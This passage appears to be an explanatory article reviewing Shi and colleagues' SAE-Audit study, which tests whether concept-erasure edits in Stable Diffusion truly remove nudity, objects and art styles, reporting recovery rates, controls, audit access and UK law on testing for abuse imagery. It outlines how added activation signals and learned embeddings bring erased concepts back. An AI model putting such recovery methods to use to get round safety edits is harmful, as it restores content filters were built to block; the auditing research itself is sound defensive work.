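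| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 71 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 77 / 0 |
| Cat | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 62 / 0 |
| Seurat | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| Monet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Spider-Man | 24 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

All five nudity pairs that reached the test showed recovery. False alarms from NudeNet are unlikely to explain this, since it rarely flagged images made with the random signal.

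### How far to trust the recovery rates

Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory. They ran the audit with two rules for choosing layers and counted a pair as recovered if either rule succeeded. One rule alone gave 22 recoveries and the other 37. They had also seen some test results before finalizing parts of the method, and they reused test scenes when they compared the rules.

They then kept the procedure fixed and tried it on new scenes, with cats erased by UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the concept signal and in none of 48 with the random signal. This 14.6-point difference is a real effect, but it falls below their threshold for recovery. The new test was harder, since the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 images even from the original model. Still, the concept signal restored only a third of the original model's detections, whereas the exploratory rate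 for this pair was 76%.

People also judged a sample of 20 images for each condition. An image passed if at least two of three raters agreed that it showed a recognisable cat and matched the rest of the prompt. Ten images passed with the concept signal, one with the random signal, and 16 from the original model. No one ran this check for nudity, so the nudity result, which matters most for safety filtering, depends on NudeNet alone.

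The detectors for other concepts sometimes rewarded fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. The Seurat rates are especially doubtful because the classifier had to choose from a list of artists and a few general labels. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the list, the rate for ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, because the signal had mostly brought back dots of paint. The original model's rate fell only from 88% to 75%.

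A small trial on a version of Flux, which used a dog breed as the concept, was less convincing. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the concept signal and 8 of 48 with the random one. As with suppression, results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to transformers.

### From "recovered" to "never removed"

It is tempting to conclude from a successful recovery that the concept was in the model all along. The argument would run:

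1. The edited model does not draw the concept when an ordinary prompt asks for it.
2. It does draw the concept when the auditor adds the signal.
3. A random signal of similar strength does not have this effect.
4. The signal does not itself supply the ability to draw the concept.
5. Therefore the edited model kept that ability, and the edit never removed the concept.

SAE-Audit checks the first premise before it starts. The second premise holds for about half of the images that people judged, and is less certain for images checked only by a detector. The random control supports the third, at least in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

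The fourth premise is the weak one, because the signal comes from the original model. Shi and colleagues added a cat signal to an edited model while asking for dogs, and a detector found cats in 29 of 40 images. It found cats in two images without the signal and in three with a random signal. The cat signal evidently carries enough information to introduce an unrequested cat.

Another of their controls supports the same conclusion. They built signals from features whose response to the concept had survived the edit. Under one of the layer rules, these signals had almost no effect, with an average detection rate of 4%, compared with 22% for signals built from features that the edit had weakened. This shows that the choice of features matters, but also that the audit works by restoring what the edit removed.

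Still, the signal can't contain a whole picture of a cat. It consists of one vector at each of three layers, at most 3,840 numbers in all, and the audit adds the same vectors at every location, so they can't specify where the ears go in a particular scene. In the successful images, the edited model produced a recognisable cat in the right surroundings from this signal, so its weights must still hold some of the knowledge needed to draw one. The argument is weaker for textures, such as fur or dots of paint, which a model could plausibly produce from the same signal at every location.

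The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the fifth statement. The edit weakened the link between the word and the concept's internal signal, but left intact much of what the model uses to turn such a signal into a picture. One would expect this from a method that makes a model avoid a concept. Five of the six methods in this test changed only cross-attention, where the prompt enters the model.

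Testing the same signal on a model edited by gradient ascent would help show whether the signal alone is producing the cats. If it failed to produce cats there, it could not be the only cause. A model trained from scratch on data without cats would be a worse control, because its internal directions would probably differ from the original model's, and the signal could fail for that reason alone.

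### When nothing comes back

When an auditor fails to recover a concept, the failure rules out only the signals, layers and strengths the auditor tried. Shi and colleagues write that such a failure is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

In the paper's own tests, SAE-Audit reached at most 12% for Van Gogh erased with ESD-x, while a learned text embedding, which needs example images, brought the style back in every test image. Monet seemed more thoroughly erased, and only the last test found any sign of the style. Learned embeddings and prompt searches didn't recover it, and SAE-Audit scored zero for every erasure method. The last test used no SAE, only the difference between the original model's average activations with and without the style. It made the detector report Monet in 88% of images from one ESD model, though these images often had the brushwork without the composition.

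Under the more successful layer rule, using the dictionary doubled the average detection rate, from 20% for the plain difference to 40% for SAE-Audit's signal. The SAE features did better on objects and nudity but worse on styles. SAE-Audit's way of choosing features may not be the best, however. In a further test on new cat images, features chosen with SAeUron's score produced a cat in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 for SAE-Audit's.

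Failed attempts to recover a concept are more informative when they use different methods. If prompt searches, learned embeddings, half-finished images, added signals and brief fine-tuning all fail, any remaining methods are probably hard to find. The auditor should report each attempt and the resources it took, so that readers can judge what an attacker would need.

### Who can carry out an audit

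Anyone who can send prompts to a service can run an output audit, but the audit tests the whole service, including its moderation. OpenAI could report how its generator behaved without the moderation stack, but an outsider would have seen only the outputs that passed it. Recovery audits need the model's files, and SAE-Audit also needs the original, unedited model. A company that releases only the edited version has to give auditors private access to the original or run SAE-Audit itself.

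Computing power is a smaller obstacle. SAE-Audit takes about an hour and a half on four data-centre graphics cards for each pair of concept and method. Keeping the necessary files can be harder. Shi and colleagues had to rebuild their audit from public weights for the new test on cats because the original edited models and SAEs were no longer available.

Independent tests matter because developers usually choose the detector, the threshold and the attacks when they test their own methods. Outside tests can reveal problems such as SPEED's many failures under Shi and colleagues' prompts. But Shi and colleagues trained most of the edited models themselves, and a method's developers might have found better settings. A fair audit would use a model that the developers supplied and prompts they had not seen.

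Publishing a recovery audit can also help people who want the erased content. Shi and colleagues suggest prioritizing protocols and overall results, and checking the recovery signals for risk before releasing them.

The law prevents the most important test, which is asking the model for an indecent image of a child. In the UK, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if a computer generated it, and developers have no general exemption for safety testing. An auditor who gets one from the model may have committed an offence. Stopping before the decoder produces a visible picture may not help, since the law also covers stored data that someone could convert into such an image.

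In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to allow authorised testers. These could include AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Authorisation would protect only the testers it names, and the ordinary prohibition would still apply to everyone else. Before generating anything, a developer would have to confirm that the power is in force and covers the planned test.

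Without authorisation, an auditor can test adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children separately. If the model can still generate adult nudity, that would be a warning sign. A model that passes both tests might still be able to combine the two, because generators routinely combine concepts they learned separately.

The sixth premise of the case for internal filtering, that outsiders can check that it works, is only half true for open models. Outsiders can find failures, and have found many, but they can't confirm that a concept is gone. With hosted models, outsiders can check the service but not the filter inside it. A concept dictionary gives auditors another useful test, but learned embeddings, which need no dictionary, recovered more in most of Shi and colleagues' comparisons. An output classifier is easier to audit because anyone with a copy can test it on its own.
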